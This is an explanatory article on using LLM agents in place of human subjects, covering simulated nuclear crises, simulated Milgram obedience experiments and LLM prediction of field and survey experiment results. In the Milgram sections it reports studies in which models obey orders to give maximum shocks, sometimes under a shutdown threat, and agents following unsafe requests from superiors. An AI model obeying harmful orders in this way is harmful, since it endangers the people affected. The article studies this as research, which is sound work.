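# Using LLM Agents to Study Crisis Decisions and Ethical Dilemmas in Place of Field Experiments

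## Why researchers simulate leaders, and how a simulation is built

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, receives a description of a situation, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. In the past few years, social scientists have begun to use these agents in studies for which they would once have recruited people. Some create simulated leaders by telling agents to decide as a president, a general or a chief executive, and then present them with crises that nobody could arrange for a real leader.

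One question of this kind is whether a deadline makes a head of state more likely to escalate, meaning to move a conflict to a more severe level. In the ideal test, a researcher would impose a deadline on a random half of several hundred international crises and compare how many in each half ended in an attack. Nobody will ever run that test, so political scientists have relied on methods that each provide part of the evidence it would.

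### Four ways to study a decision

The ideal test would be a field experiment, which randomly assigns people to different conditions in the setting where the behaviour normally occurs. Political scientists have run such experiments since the 1920s. *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* describes the earliest known case, in which an investigator in Chicago picked districts at random and sent them information on voter registration and encouragement to vote. Random assignment supports a causal claim. *Simulating Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2024) points out that the natural setting also makes the finding more likely to hold in other real settings.

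A laboratory experiment gives up the real setting in exchange for control. The experimenter decides what each participant sees and can therefore rule out rival explanations for differences in behaviour. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) stresses this advantage for research on collective action. But the participants are often strangers with no shared past, and little that happens in the laboratory matters to them afterwards. A written scenario study, or survey experiment, is simpler. Participants read a description of a crisis, in which the researcher randomly varies a phrase, and say what they would do. Thousands can take part, but none of them faces an opponent who reacts.

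A wargame puts people in roles and makes them deal with the results of their own moves. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) recommends the method for rare events and for topics where evidence is hard to observe. Its definition requires human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and consequences for the players' moves, though researchers who replace every player with an LLM agent still tend to call the result a wargame. Wargames may well come closer to real decisions than questionnaires do, but Tecott (2022), reviewing the article in *Article Review 157*, considers it "still a leap" to conclude that players facing the destruction of cities on paper behave as policymakers would. A richer scenario also makes it harder to tell which part of it influenced the players.

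### What rules out a field experiment on a crisis

The most obvious obstacle to field experiments on crises is harm, since a researcher who set off a crisis to study it would endanger people who never agreed to take part. The same concern limits much milder manipulations. *Simulating Team Psychological Safety with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers cannot ethically make real work teams afraid to speak up, because evidence links such conditions to anxiety and burnout.

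Another obstacle is that a president who knows that researchers have staged the crisis will probably not act as in a real one, but a president who doesn't know cannot give informed consent. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* notes that people may change their behaviour when they know they are in an experiment, which is why many prominent studies don't tell them. Ethics committees sometimes accept this. For *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, a field experiment in which researchers sent corrections to Twitter users, a committee at MIT waived informed consent, partly because the study posed no more than minimal risk. A staged missile alert would exceed that level, and guidance from the University of Pittsburgh states that US regulations make no provision for deception in research above minimal risk. *Deception about study purpose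 does not affect participant behavior* counts Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks, among the cases that led to stricter rules. The American Political Science Association's principles of 2020, which *Implementing New Norms for Research with Human Participants* summarises, also ask scholars to report likely effects on broader political processes, and an experiment on a head of state could alter the politics of a whole country.

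Even without the ethical objections, researchers would lack cases to study. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, a study in which language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, observes that in about eighty years no one has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers. That record may be misleading, because scholars can only observe crises that ended without nuclear use. Participants are also scarce. Vis and Stolwijk, in *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites*, point out that political elites are a small population by definition. Nine states have nuclear weapons, so a study of their current leaders could recruit at most nine people.

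Cost rules out fewer studies than ethics or rarity do, but it shapes what researchers attempt. Tecott calls wargames extremely resource intensive. Wang, Tang and He (2025), in *From ChatGPT to DeepSeek*, estimate that paying 1,000 human participants in Singapore for one hour would cost 10,000 to 30,000 Singapore dollars. Qu, in *No Humans Were Harmed in the Making of This Paper*, cites an early simulation that cost $29 and was equivalent to a survey of more than 2,000 people. A simulation's low cost is not evidence that its answers are accurate.

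Finally, researchers can restart a simulation from the same point as often as they like, which they cannot do with a real crisis. Nobody can go back to October 1962, give President Kennedy another two weeks and see whether the Cuban missile crisis ends differently. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) refers to this advantage when it describes simulation as a means of controlled, repeatable and counterfactual analysis.

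### One simulated turn

Most simulations of leaders share a simple structure. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, reviewed more than 50 papers on human studies and reduced the researcher's interactions with participants to two operations: showing them something, or asking them something and recording the answer. Ordinary program code handles everything else. Payne's nuclear game is a more elaborate example, and a single turn contains nearly every part found in other studies.

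The turn begins with a briefing on what the dispute is about, what the agent's state could lose and how its forces compare with its opponent's. One briefing lists the agent's share as 39% of total conventional power but 57% of total nuclear power. The agent also receives an intelligence assessment of its opponent and a statement of how reliable that assessment is.

A persona prompt describes the character the model will play. In Payne's simulation, President Alpha is young, Harvard-educated, cautious and worried about appearing weak, with a moderate tolerance for risk. Premier Beta rose from humble origins through cunning, likes dramatic gestures and tolerates high risk. Payne based their states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, partly so that the models could draw on what they had learned about such confrontations. This makes the agents better informed, but it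 also makes their strategic reasoning harder to distinguish from familiarity with the Cold War.

The designer next has to decide what a simulated leader remembers, because a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next unless the program supplies the text again. Payne's agents see what the opponent announced and what it then did in each of the last five turns. A serious betrayal stays on the record for longer and loses about 15% of its weight per turn. Liu and colleagues add a type of question whose answer the program does not store, so a researcher can ask a simulated president how likely war is without affecting the president's later decisions.

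The agent then chooses what to do, either from a menu or in free text. In Payne's game, it first assesses the situation, then predicts the opponent's next move, and then picks a public signal and a private action, which need not match. Both come from a menu of 30 options that runs from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne showed the agent only verbal descriptions of the options and hid their numerical values so that the models would not treat the crisis as an optimisation problem. A menu makes runs easy to compare, but it limits the leader to options fixed in advance. With free text, the agent can write out any move it likes, but someone else must interpret it.

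That work is adjudication, the step that decides what happens in the simulated world. Payne's program uses formulas to do this. It reveals both actions at once, shifts territory towards the side that took the more severe action, reduces both armies and checks whether either side has won. These formulas build in a theory of how crises work. Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward has a hidden severity value of 175, while a full-scale conventional assault has a value of 80, so by the basic rule a side that only deploys its weapons gains territory from a side that attacks. An agent that reads its own history can learn that more severe actions win territory.

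Wargamers call such a procedure rigid adjudication. In free adjudication, a referee relies on professional judgement, and in semi-rigid adjudication, the referee may overrule the result the rules produce. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much this choice matters when the referee is an AI model. The test used 378 player actions from nine games in which a referee set a target number and a twenty-sided die decided success. Epstein held the dice rolls fixed and had the same AI judges rule twice on the same actions. Between the two passes, 3 to 6% of outcomes changed when the judges could only adjust the rulebook's target, compared with 14 to 16% when they set the target themselves. The test did not measure which rulings were right, but a researcher who leaves adjudication to a model's free judgement should expect similar noise, separate from any variation in the leaders' decisions.

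The program then adds the turn to the record and uses the updated record to write the next briefing. This repeats until one side wins or the turns run out, and one complete play is called a run.

### Changing one factor

Payne ran nine games without a deadline and twelve with one. The comparison bears on the opening question, but Payne acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the scenario, because the games with deadlines used different stories from the games without them. In one deadline story, mining permits expire after 15 turns and the side with more territory takes everything; in another, the enemy is plotting to overthrow the government.

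A cleaner design changes only one thing. In an invented example, a neighbouring state demands that a simulated president withdraw troops from a border province. The researcher runs the crisis 100 times and adds the words "by the end of turn six" to the demand in half the runs. The persona prompt, the menu of actions and the adjudication rules stay the same, the neighbour follows a fixed script, and every run stops after turn six. The researcher then counts the runs in each group in which the president orders an air strike.

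| Condition | Runs | Runs with an air strike | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 50 | 31 | 62% |
| No deadline | 50 | 19 | 38% |

The treatment effect is the difference in outcome that the deadline causes, and the estimate here is 62 − 38 = 24 percentage points. Some of this difference may be chance, since the same prompt can give different results in different runs. The standard error of the difference is √(0.62 × 0.38/50 + 0.38 × 0.62/50), or about 9.7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 43 points. With 500 runs in each condition and the same shares, the interval would shrink to about 18 to 30 points.

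Those extra runs would cost very little, but they would only show more precisely how one model behaves under one persona prompt and one wording. They would not reduce the researcher's uncertainty about presidents, since none took part. Liu and colleagues note that simulated behaviour also depends on the phrasing of the prompt, the order of the options and the format of the answer, so the 24 points may be fragile even as a finding about the model. A careful researcher would repeat the comparison with several wordings and more than one model.

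### Known odds, unknown odds and other players

Leaders in a crisis decide under uncertainty, but the word covers situations that call for different reasoning. Sometimes the odds are known, which economists usually call risk. For example, if a move in a game succeeds on a roll of 15 or more on a twenty-sided die, the player can weigh a 30% chance of success against the gain.

When the odds are unknown, which economists call ambiguity, the player has evidence but no probability. In Payne's simulation, Alpha learns that its intelligence on Beta is of moderate reliability "with significant gaps" and has to decide how much to trust it. The odds of an event can be known to one person and unknown to another. Payne set the chance that a nuclear-level move accidentally becomes more severe at 5, 10 or 15%, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation, but a player who sees only that accidents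 happen doesn't know these odds.

Uncertainty about what another player will do is different again, because that player is also trying to anticipate. Payne's leaders move simultaneously, so each must forecast the other's choice instead of reacting to it, and both may escalate in the belief that the other will back down. A fixed probability cannot describe such an opponent, because its behaviour depends partly on what it expects the player to do. The distinction affects how far to trust the agents. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) reports that earlier studies suggest language models reproduce many human behaviours in clearly specified tasks with little ambiguity, but crises between leaders are seldom like that.

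### Stand-in or object of study

A researcher could publish the invented 24 points as evidence about presidents, in which case the agent's choices matter only so far as they indicate what people would do. The researcher could also publish them as a finding about the model, which is of interest in its own right now that defence ministries are exploring the use of AI in crisis decisions. Liu and colleagues explain why the two uses require different evidence. A claim about people requires evidence that agents and people respond alike. If the study is about the model, its choices are equally informative whether or not they match human behaviour.

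Payne's study offers the games both as a warning about how these models reason and as a tool for studying strategy, but as a tool only after calibration against human reasoning. Other papers place similar limits on simulated stand-ins. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats simulated societies as sources of hypotheses and as pre-tests. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues for a clear distinction between such exploratory use and methods with statistical guarantees, which remains central to the debate over validation.

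Behavioural realism is the extent to which agents act as people do, in their averages, their variety and their reasons. Agents can match people's average behaviour without matching its variety, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a single model can simulate people who truly differ, whatever personas it is given. External validity is the extent to which a result holds for people, settings and stakes outside the study. It matters for both uses, since a model that orders air strikes as a fictional premier may give quite different advice inside a real ministry.

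The two problems add up when agents are used as stand-ins. Even if an agent matched human wargamers perfectly, down to the reasons they give, a researcher would learn only what wargamers do. Tecott's doubt about whether wargamers behave like policymakers would remain.

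## Simulating Milgram's obedience experiment

Researchers can most easily judge how well LLM agents stand in for people when people have already faced the same task, because the human results serve as a benchmark. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment provides such a benchmark for a situation that no researcher could now recreate in full.

### The experiment of 1963

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men from the New Haven area for what they believed was a study of memory at Yale University. Each subject drew lots with an accomplice posing as another subject, and the draw was rigged so that the subject was always the "teacher" and the accomplice the "learner". The teacher watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair in the next room, then sat at a panel of 30 switches labelled from 15 to 450 volts. He had to give the learner a shock for every wrong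 answer, moving up one switch each time. The shocks were fake, but the subjects rated the pain of the last ones they gave at an average of 13.4 out of 14.

The learner made no protest until the 20th switch, 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again after 315 volts and then fell silent. Whenever a subject balked, the experimenter gave up to four fixed orders in sequence, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on", and ended the session if the subject still refused after the fourth. Fourteen Yale psychology students who read a description of the experiment predicted, on average, that 1.2% of people would continue to the end. Of the 40 men tested, 26 did, and none stopped before 300 volts.

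An ethics board today would object to the deception, the strain on the subjects and the experimenter telling them they had no choice. Medical Xpress (2008) reported that ethics codes and other controls had effectively prevented exact replications. *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) came closest, using a version in which the learner first protests aloud at 150 volts. Burger stopped all 70 participants at that point and, according to Discover's *In Repeat of Milgram's Electric Shock Experiment, People Still Pull the Lever*, repeatedly reminded them that they could quit.

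The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that 70% of Burger's participants were willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in the 1960s. In Milgram's experiment, 79% of the subjects who passed that point continued to 450 volts. If the same pattern held, about 55% of Burger's participants (0.70 × 0.79) would have gone to the end. Even with the closest modern study of people, researchers therefore have to infer what would happen over the last 20 switches.

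### From laboratory to prompt

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2023, first posted in 2022), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai ran all 30 levels with 100 simulated subjects. Each subject's persona prompt was only a name, which combined "Mr." or "Ms." with one of ten common surnames from each of five racial groups. Half the simulated subjects were therefore women, while all of Milgram's were men. The model was text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 generation.

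The prompt is written as a record of one person's actions in a study of memory and learning. It describes Yale, the drawing of lots, the straps, the switches and a practice round. At each shock level, the program adds a fixed passage with the voltage and the learner's behaviour, followed by the subject's name. The model continues in free text, for instance by writing that Mr. Lopez shocks the learner and moves on to the next question. The program keeps only the first sentence.

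Aher and colleagues had the same model interpret that sentence by making two either-or choices: whether the subject stopped the experiment, and whether the subject shocked the victim. If the subject did neither, the program inserts the next of Milgram's orders and repeats the level. A run ends when it reaches 450 volts, when the model classifies a sentence as stopping the experiment, or when the subject disobeys for the fifth time at one level. The researchers added the choice about stopping after pilot runs in which the model kept writing that the subject had ended the experiment.

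This classification was imperfect. Twenty-five runs ended early, but in the last sentence of five of them, the subject only looks to, calls, notifies or checks with the experimenter. In two more, the experimenter steps in to prevent the shock. Milgram's experimenter would have told a hesitant subject to carry on, so some of these runs might have continued under his procedure.

The setup also differs from the earlier simulations of leaders, where the prompt addressed the model as the person in the situation. Here the model narrates what a named person did, so the result may reflect how such stories usually go.

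### 75 of 100 against 26 of 40

In the simulation, 75 of the 100 subjects went to the end, compared with 65% of Milgram's 40 men. The standard error of this 10-point gap is √(0.75 × 0.25/100 + 0.65 × 0.35/40), or about 8.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −7 to 27 points. Because the interval includes both zero and gaps as large as 20 points, we cannot conclude either that the rates differ or that they match. More runs would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from Milgram's small sample. Even an unlimited number of simulated subjects would leave an interval of about −5 to 25 points.

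The table gives the percentage of subjects who delivered each shock, not just the last one. Its last column refers to a second scenario, explained below, in which subjects submerge a driver in water and the number of submersions replaces the voltage.

| Shock delivered | Milgram's subjects (40) | Simulated Milgram (100) | Simulated submersion (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th (300 volts) | 100 | 98 | 96 |
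| 21st (315 volts) | 87.5 | 80 | 84 |
| 22nd (330 volts) | 77.5 | 80 | 84 |
| 23rd (345 volts) | 72.5 | 78 | 77 |
| 25th (375 volts) | 67.5 | 78 | 75 |
| 30th (450 volts) | 65 | 75 | 75 |

Obedience first dropped sharply at the same point in the simulation as in Milgram's experiment, just after the learner stops answering. Five of Milgram's 14 defiant subjects stopped at 300 volts and the other nine stopped over the next five levels, whereas 18 of the simulation's 25 early endings came at 300 volts and only five came later. The model thus reproduced the turning point better than the gradual spread of human resistance after it, although 14 people is a small sample for estimating that spread.

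### Had the model read about the experiment?

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes an experiment or its results, so the model may recall the answer. Aher and colleagues consider it almost certain that the training data described Milgram's study. Their prompt never names Milgram, but it mentions Yale, a study of memory and learning, and a shock generator with 30 switches. A model trained on textbook accounts could reproduce high obedience and a drop at 300 volts without simulating anyone's response to authority.

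To address this, the researchers wrote a new scenario. In it, a company pays people $100 to join a study of which voices best keep a tired driver awake. The subject reads passages to a woman in a driving simulator and presses a button to submerge her chamber in water whenever she drives dangerously. After the 20th submersion she pulls over and honks her horn, and after the 22nd she makes no more noise. Again, 75 of 100 simulated subjects continued to the end.

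This makes word-for-word recall a less likely explanation, but the model could still have recognised the plot. The new scenario keeps Milgram's punishment schedule, turning point and final order, and its other orders are nearly the same. Aher and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and regard it as partly unavoidable in a test of the same behaviour. The scenario also has no human benchmark, so nobody knows whether 75% is close to what people would do. Because the paper prints the scenario in full, later models may have been trained on it.

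*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows how much recognizing a classic experiment can affect a model's answers. It adapted Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which several accomplices give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line and about a third of real participants go along with them. When the prompt did not name the experiment, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed. When the prompt named it, the model conformed in 83.3% of trials, and in 39.2% when invented symbols replaced the lines. Naming the experiment hardly changed the behavior of two Llama models. Bose cautions that the name may simply have worked as an instruction, but either way, gpt-oss-120B's conformity depended on the prompt's wording.

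Researchers often choose experiments because they are famous, but that fame also makes contamination likely. *CoBRA* (2025), which uses Milgram's design to measure agents' deference to authority, selected experiments for their historical significance and record of replication. According to *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), *CoBRA* scores agents on eight classic experiments, including Milgram's, and adjusts their behaviour towards a target level of bias. Once a researcher has set an agent's obedience in this way, its agreement with Milgram's 65% obedience rate is no longer a test of the simulation.

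### Obedience in newer models

The model that Aher and colleagues used is long out of date. In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) tested 11 newer open models in 2,640 runs. The model itself plays the teacher and must begin each answer with a word for pressing the button or for refusing. The learner and the experimenter follow fixed scripts. The panel has 12 buttons, and the experimenter can give at most five orders in the whole session, whereas Milgram's experimenter restarted his sequence of four each time a subject balked.

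The researchers varied whether the experimenter threatened to shut the model down, whether the program faked half of the button presses, and whether the model could see its own earlier comments. In the condition closest to Milgram's, with no threat, no faked presses and all comments kept, 65 of 330 runs (20%) reached the last button. The next table compares this condition with the one that differs only in removing the comments.

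| Model | Runs out of 30 reaching the last button, comments kept | Comments removed |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 28 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 | 20 |
| Gemma 3n | 15 | 30 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1 | 7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Kimi-K2.5, GLM-4.5-Air | 0 each | 0 each |

The average of 20% describes none of these models well, since three of them account for 63 of the 65 runs. It would also change with the choice of models, so it can't be treated as an obedience rate for a population. Some of the obedience may come from the software. The two gpt-oss models often broke the required answer format, apparently while refusing, and the program discarded those answers and asked again. Pihlakas and Dagohoy report that a retry could then produce compliance, though they have not yet confirmed that most of the invalid answers were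 refusals.

A second recent study points the other way. In CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa describes 80 runs with agents that included two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. The agent went to 450 volts in 79% of the runs. The agents later rated higher shocks as less moral than lower ones. Ben-Zion contrasts the 79% with an expectation of results like Milgram's, but the same calculation as before gives a gap of 14 points with an interval of about −3 to 31, which includes zero.

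The figure was probably raised by the researchers' practice of telling a model to imagine being human when it refused on the grounds that it was an AI. This instruction is reasonable when models are standing in for people, but in a study of the model itself it removes some refusals that should count.

Work on deployed agents treats obedience as a fault. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, a preprint covering 20 models and about ten million clinical scenarios, defines following an explicit but harmful order as a safety failure in itself. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes a study in which agents cast as subordinates were more likely to follow unsafe requests from their superiors. A social psychologist who needs realistic subordinates would want to keep this tendency, even though a developer would want to train it away.

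### Conscience or safety training

Every refusal by a model in a simulated Milgram experiment is hard to interpret. Milgram's defiant subjects talked about the man in the next room, and one said "I'll hurt his heart" before he quit. A current model may refuse because its developer trained it to decline harmful requests, and its refusal would then be weak evidence of how people come to defy authority.

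Several results favour this explanation. The same script produced between 0 and 28 complete runs out of 30, depending on the model, which suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal. The models also stopped at different points than people did. None of Milgram's men stopped before two-thirds of the way up the panel, while five of the 11 open models stopped on average before the halfway point, and MiniMax-M2.5 pressed fewer than one button on average. This comparison is rough because the scripts differ.

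Refusals also depend on features of the prompt that have little to do with the victim. DeepSeek-V3 went from 0 complete runs to 18 when the program deleted the model's earlier comments. Bose found that a one-sentence persona, whether agreeable or disagreeable, sharply reduced refusals in a task about dividing points between groups. None of these studies isolates the effect of safety training. A direct test would give the same script to one model before and after that training.

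The models that never reached the last button resemble the students in the original study who predicted that almost nobody would obey. Aher and colleagues observe that people's actions sometimes contradict their answers to questions. Safety training teaches a model what it ought to do, but Milgram's experiment became famous because people did not act as they ought to have.

### The missing distress

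The simulations spared human subjects a severe ordeal. Milgram saw men sweat, tremble, stutter and dig their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter, and three had uncontrollable seizures, one so violent that the experimenter had to halt the session. An observer described a confident businessman who became "a twitching, stuttering wreck" within 20 minutes but obeyed to the end.

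Milgram counted this tension as the second of two surprising findings, alongside the obedience itself. Men who shook and begged to stop were plainly not indifferent to the learner, so Milgram could conclude, as he could not have from a count of shocks alone, that many of them were acting against their own values when they obeyed.

The simulated records also contain distress, but only as text. At 360 volts, the model wrote that Mr. Lopez "is now sweating and shaking". A little earlier, it described him as troubled by the learner's screams, although the learner was silent in the script. Pihlakas and Dagohoy also report that models' outputs expressed distress while the models complied, but they have not yet measured how much. Such sentences may only repeat what accounts of the experiment usually contain.

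Researchers who want to study the stress of giving shocks still need human participants, though the victim may not have to seem real. Microsoft's *Would You Give a Virtual Electric Shock to an Avatar?* describes an experiment in which researchers measured people's stress before and after they gave shocks to a virtual character. Stress rose even among participants who had cheated to resist the instructions.

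## Predicting the results of real field experiments

Milgram's experiment is only one benchmark, and a poor one, because it is so famous that its results may be in a model's training data. Economists and management researchers have published hundreds of field experiments that few people outside those disciplines have heard of, on matters such as tax letters, salary negotiations and gym attendance. If a model can predict their results from the design alone, researchers have better reason to think that simulation could replace some fieldwork.

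### Observer mode and participant mode

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tried to predict the results of 15 field experiments on management, marketing and information systems. They used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, in two ways.

In observer mode, the model forecasts the result from outside the experiment. It reads the experiment's aim, treatment, outcome measures, participants, duration and procedure, then chooses among three versions of each finding: the published one, its opposite, and a statement that there is no relationship. The researchers repeated the questions 30 times and counted the correct answers.

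In participant mode, the model plays one of the subjects. The prompt describes what "you" experience in the treatment or control group, without mentioning an experiment, and asks for a decision, such as whether to buy another unit of a product. The program collects five answers to each version of the prompt and compares the averages. A finding counts as reproduced if the difference between the groups is in the same direction as the published result. Studies of simulated leaders use a similar method.

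Observer mode was right about 66% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Participant mode averaged 47.9%, which is no better than guessing between an increase and a decrease. The table shows the percentage of findings each mode got right in nine of the 15 papers.

| Subject of the experiment | Observer mode | Participant mode |
|---|---|---|
| Online recommendations and willingness to pay | 100 | 100 |
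| Compensation after a data breach | 100 | 60 |
| Women, men and salary negotiation | 75 | 0 |
| Letters about tax evasion | 72 | 0 |
| Combining gym visits with audiobooks | 69 | 0 |
| Human-like customer service chatbots | 32 | 100 |
| Reciprocity and healthy behaviour | 31 | 0 |
| Gender diversity in business teams | 27 | 0 |
| Information about a product's popularity | 0 | 33 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that the model was weak on gender differences and on subjects involving social norms, such as popularity and reciprocity. They suggest that it lacks awareness of social pressure. But they base this on roughly one paper per topic. Observer mode did fairly well on salary negotiation, which also involves gender, and participant mode reproduced both of the chatbot findings it could test.

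The researchers blame participant mode's low score mainly on their software, which lost many details when it rewrote the description of an experiment as instructions to a participant. The small number of answers probably also contributed. If a letter changes what three people in a hundred do, five answers per group will rarely reveal the effect.

To check whether the model was recalling results from its training data, the team repeated the exercise with five papers that became public after that data ended. Observer mode scored 60.2% and participant mode 66.7%. Recall is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but observer mode's scores on these papers ranged from 10% to 100%, so the averages mean little.

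### The same test on 276 experiments

The same team soon ran a much larger test of observer mode. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) took 1,261 findings from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals and tested whether GPT-4o could tell them from alternative claims. For example, one finding was that housing vouchers reduce employment, and the alternatives were that they increase it and that the two are unrelated. GPT-4o chose correctly 75% of the time, or 78% when the prompt first asked it to identify the experiment's decisive features.

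Random guessing would again score 33%, but that baseline is probably too low. Journals tend to publish experiments that found a relationship, so ignoring the "no relationship" option and guessing at random between the other two might score close to 50%.

Accuracy also varied sharply around the average. The model was right almost every time on 71% of the findings and wrong almost every time on 18%. A researcher who asks the same question 20 times and always gets the same answer therefore learns little about whether it is correct.

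A study's topic is also a weak guide to which answers a researcher can trust. The larger sample did not confirm the general weakness on gender. For findings about ethnicity or ethical dilemmas, accuracy varied with whether their tone was positive or negative, but topic and tone together explained less than 2% of the variation for GPT-4o with the longer prompt.

Accuracy was highest for papers published in 2024, after the model's training data ended, which the team takes as a sign that the model relied little on memory. This check is weaker than the one on the five new papers, because economists often circulate their results for years before journal publication.

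### The correlation of 0.85 in survey experiments

The best-known success in this field concerns survey experiments. In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments run on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 answer in the role of many different Americans under each condition, then calculated the simulated effects as differences between the conditions' average answers. Across 476 effects, the correlation between simulated and real effects was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship.

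The published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It reports that the model was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of human judges, and that correlations stayed high for studies that were not public before the model's training data ended. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites the earlier version's correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies. But the simulations systematically overestimated effect sizes.

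Further training on human answers may improve such predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and the models then simulated unseen studies more accurately. Success rates are also high for many laboratory and scenario studies. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* cites a project that replicated about 75% of 156 psychology and management experiments.

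### Why the field is harder than a survey

In a survey experiment, a model can read the same text as the participants and choose from the same answers, so the prompt contains almost everything that differs between the treatment and control groups. In a field experiment with tax letters, the letter arrives among other bills, some people never open it, and the researcher measures what they have paid months later. A prompt can't contain all of that. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) state formally that an agent can stand in for a customer only if nothing outside the customer's profile, such as mood or current intentions, affects the response. They expect this assumption to fail in practice.

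Field experiments also usually measure actions, which models seem to predict less well than opinions. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared the two using a single experiment that had tested 11 messages about climate change on 59,508 people in 62 countries, measuring their beliefs, support for policies and environmental action. Li and Ji gave three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the profiles of the real participants and asked for their responses. All three models made their largest errors on action, both for individual responses and for the effects of the messages.

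The likely reason is that the models tie what people do too closely to what they believe. The correlation between belief and action was only 0.11 among the human participants, but 0.39 in the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and 0.75 with a prompt to reason from a person's values and norms. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite case, the predicted effects on belief and policy support generally fell, as expected, but the predicted effects on action followed no consistent pattern. Larger models may do better. In crisis simulations, predicting actions accurately matters more than predicting opinions accurately, because researchers want to know what a leader would do.

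Li and Ji also found that predicting individual responses accurately does not guarantee predicting the effects of messages accurately. The models were almost as accurate as two simple regression methods on individual responses, but their errors on the messages' effects were about twice as large.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also found lower correlations for 15 megastudies, large experiments that each compare many treatments, than for surveys. Human experts' pooled forecasts for the megastudies were about as accurate as the model's, so part of the difficulty probably comes from the experiments rather than the model.

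### Direction, rank and size

A simulation can correctly predict an effect's direction (a letter raises payments), its rank (a phone call raises them more than a letter does), or its size. Correlation measures how well the simulated effects line up with the real ones, but not whether their sizes match, because multiplying every simulated effect by four leaves the correlation unchanged.

In an invented example, a health service considers four ways to persuade people to get vaccinated. Each additional vaccination is worth $100 to the service, so a method that raises the vaccination rate by one percentage point is worth $1 per person contacted. A simulation overestimates every effect by a factor of four.

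| Measure | Cost per person | Real effect (points) | Simulated effect (points) | Real net benefit per person | Predicted net benefit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text message | $0.50 | 1 | 4 | $0.50 | $3.50 |
| Letter | $1 | 2 | 8 | $1 | $7 |
| Phone call | $4 | 3 | 12 | −$1 | $8 |
| Home visit | $15 | 5 | 20 | −$10 | $5 |

The simulation predicts the direction and ranking of all four effects correctly, and its correlation with the real effects is exactly 1. Yet it would lead the health service to choose the phone call. With 100,000 people, the service would expect to gain $800,000 but would lose $100,000, whereas it would have gained $100,000 with the letter.

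The error would also make a real trial too small if researchers used the simulation to plan it. The number of participants a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who expects an effect four times too large will recruit only a sixteenth of the people required. The trial may then fail to detect an effect even though the measure works.

### Simulated customers

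Companies constantly run field experiments called A/B tests, in which they randomly show customers different versions of a page or advertisement. Researchers can use these tests to check participant mode on a larger scale. Hut and Masoero, who work at Amazon, simulated 67 past marketing tests from a large online retailer. For each test, they created 1,000 agents, gave each the profile of a real customer who had taken part, and asked each agent whether that customer would click on each version.

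The agents got the direction right in 70% of the tests, but Hut and Masoero show that this proves little. Always predicting an increase would have scored 57%, and the real effects were so small and noisy that repeating the real test would have agreed with the first result only 69% of the time. The agents also tended to predict increases, which helps in a sample where most effects are positive. Agreement in direction with a single human test, which *AgentA/B* (2025) reports for its simulated shoppers, is therefore very weak evidence.

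The simulated effects were also much too large, with an average error several times the size of a typical real effect. When Hut and Masoero used the simulation to decide whether each new version was better, worse or inconclusive, the decision matched the one from the real data 41% of the time, against 33% by chance. On 16 of the tests, they removed most of the error in size by using customers' earlier behaviour to adjust the agents' answers, but this kind of correction requires human data.

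### Forecasting the size directly

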